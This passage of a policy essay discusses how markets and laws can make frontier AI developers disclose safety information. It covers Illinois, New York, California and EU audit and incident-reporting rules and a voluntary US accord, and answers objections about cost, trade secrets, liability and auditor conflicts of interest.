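Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see standard disclosures as a basis for insurance, auditing, government purchasing and investors' checks. Unravelling depends on readers drawing the right inference from silence. Insurers, investors and government buyers could do this, and ordinary users would benefit without reading the disclosures themselves. An insurer that loses money whenever it underestimates a risk has good reason to charge more when a developer withholds information,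 and a government department can refuse to buy from a developer that has no audit.

The insurer and the department each get access only if they demand it as a condition of the contract. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that insurers find opaque systems hard to assess, and that many firms rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims across whole industries. Insurers also have little past experience to help them price a catastrophe.

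### What the law required by the end of 2026

Illinois went furthest towards compulsory audits. In June 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described the main requirement of Senate Bill 315 as a yearly independent audit of the safety practices behind frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits start in 2028.

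The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. Under the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. A developer could presumably comply with a vague framework, so a clean audit would not show that the framework was good.

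Developers must also report critical safety incidents to two state agencies within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Customers will learn from these reports only if somebody makes them public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California already had similar rules, and in September 2026 it began to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two new laws. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, state-recognised status. An executive order later brought some deadlines forward by about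 a year.

Neither California law requires developers to have an audit, but having one may reduce their legal liability for harm. Any such reduction subsidizes voluntary certification and lowers the threshold, as a cheaper test would. If the saving exceeded the cost of the audit, even a mediocre developer would want one, and a developer without one would look worse.

California has gone further for companion chatbots. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the law also requires independent child-safety audits.

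Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, and fine developers that refuse. A regulator with these powers can investigate a silent developer without waiting for its customers to become suspicious.

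The US federal government relied on a voluntary agreement, a White House accord signed in September 2026 by the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes it as a non-binding pledge to monitor capabilities internally, use independent external audits and have a board committee oversee the reports. If only directors see a report, customers can't use it to compare developers. A company that breaks the pledge faces no legal penalty, so the pledge is close to cheap talk until auditors publish findings.

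### Objections and replies

The most common objection to compulsory audits is their cost. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws would be expensive to follow and would hurt start-ups. CBS News reports that the Illinois law is aimed at models that bring in more than $500 million a year, which should exempt most start-ups. A $5 million audit would take at most 1 per cent of that revenue. But conflicting laws would still be a problem, and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, also said he would prefer a robust federal law to 50 different state ones.

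Developers also worry about trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. On-site evaluators may come across more secrets than remote ones, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. Their proposal would let developers remove sensitive details from a report, but evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the missing details affected the conclusions, since a developer could otherwise withhold bad results by calling them secret.

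The legal risk of documenting weaknesses is harder to deal with because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a competitor that publishes little avoids it. This is a reason to favor a mandate over voluntary disclosure, since a rule that applied to everyone would stop firms that disclose little from gaining an advantage. Protection from liability, as in California, would reduce the risk further, although too much protection would weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

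An auditor may also become too friendly with the company that pays it. A developer that can hire several auditors privately and publish only the best report can, in effect, retake a test until it passes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent this, public disclosure of financial ties and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. These rules limit conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

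Rough grades may help keep a certifier honest, because they reduce what a seller gains by corrupting it. In the uniform model, if buyers trust the certifier, the worst seller would gain 1 from a false top score under exact scoring, but only 0.5 from a false pass when the pass mark is 0.5. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that a noisy disclosure rule can sometimes keep a certifier honest by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

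Publishing some tests could teach people how to misuse a model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models resist prompts designed to get round their safeguards. The methods and overall results are public, but the prompts and code are withheld, and only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the evidence. The public can learn how often safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them, but it has to trust the people who saw the evidence.
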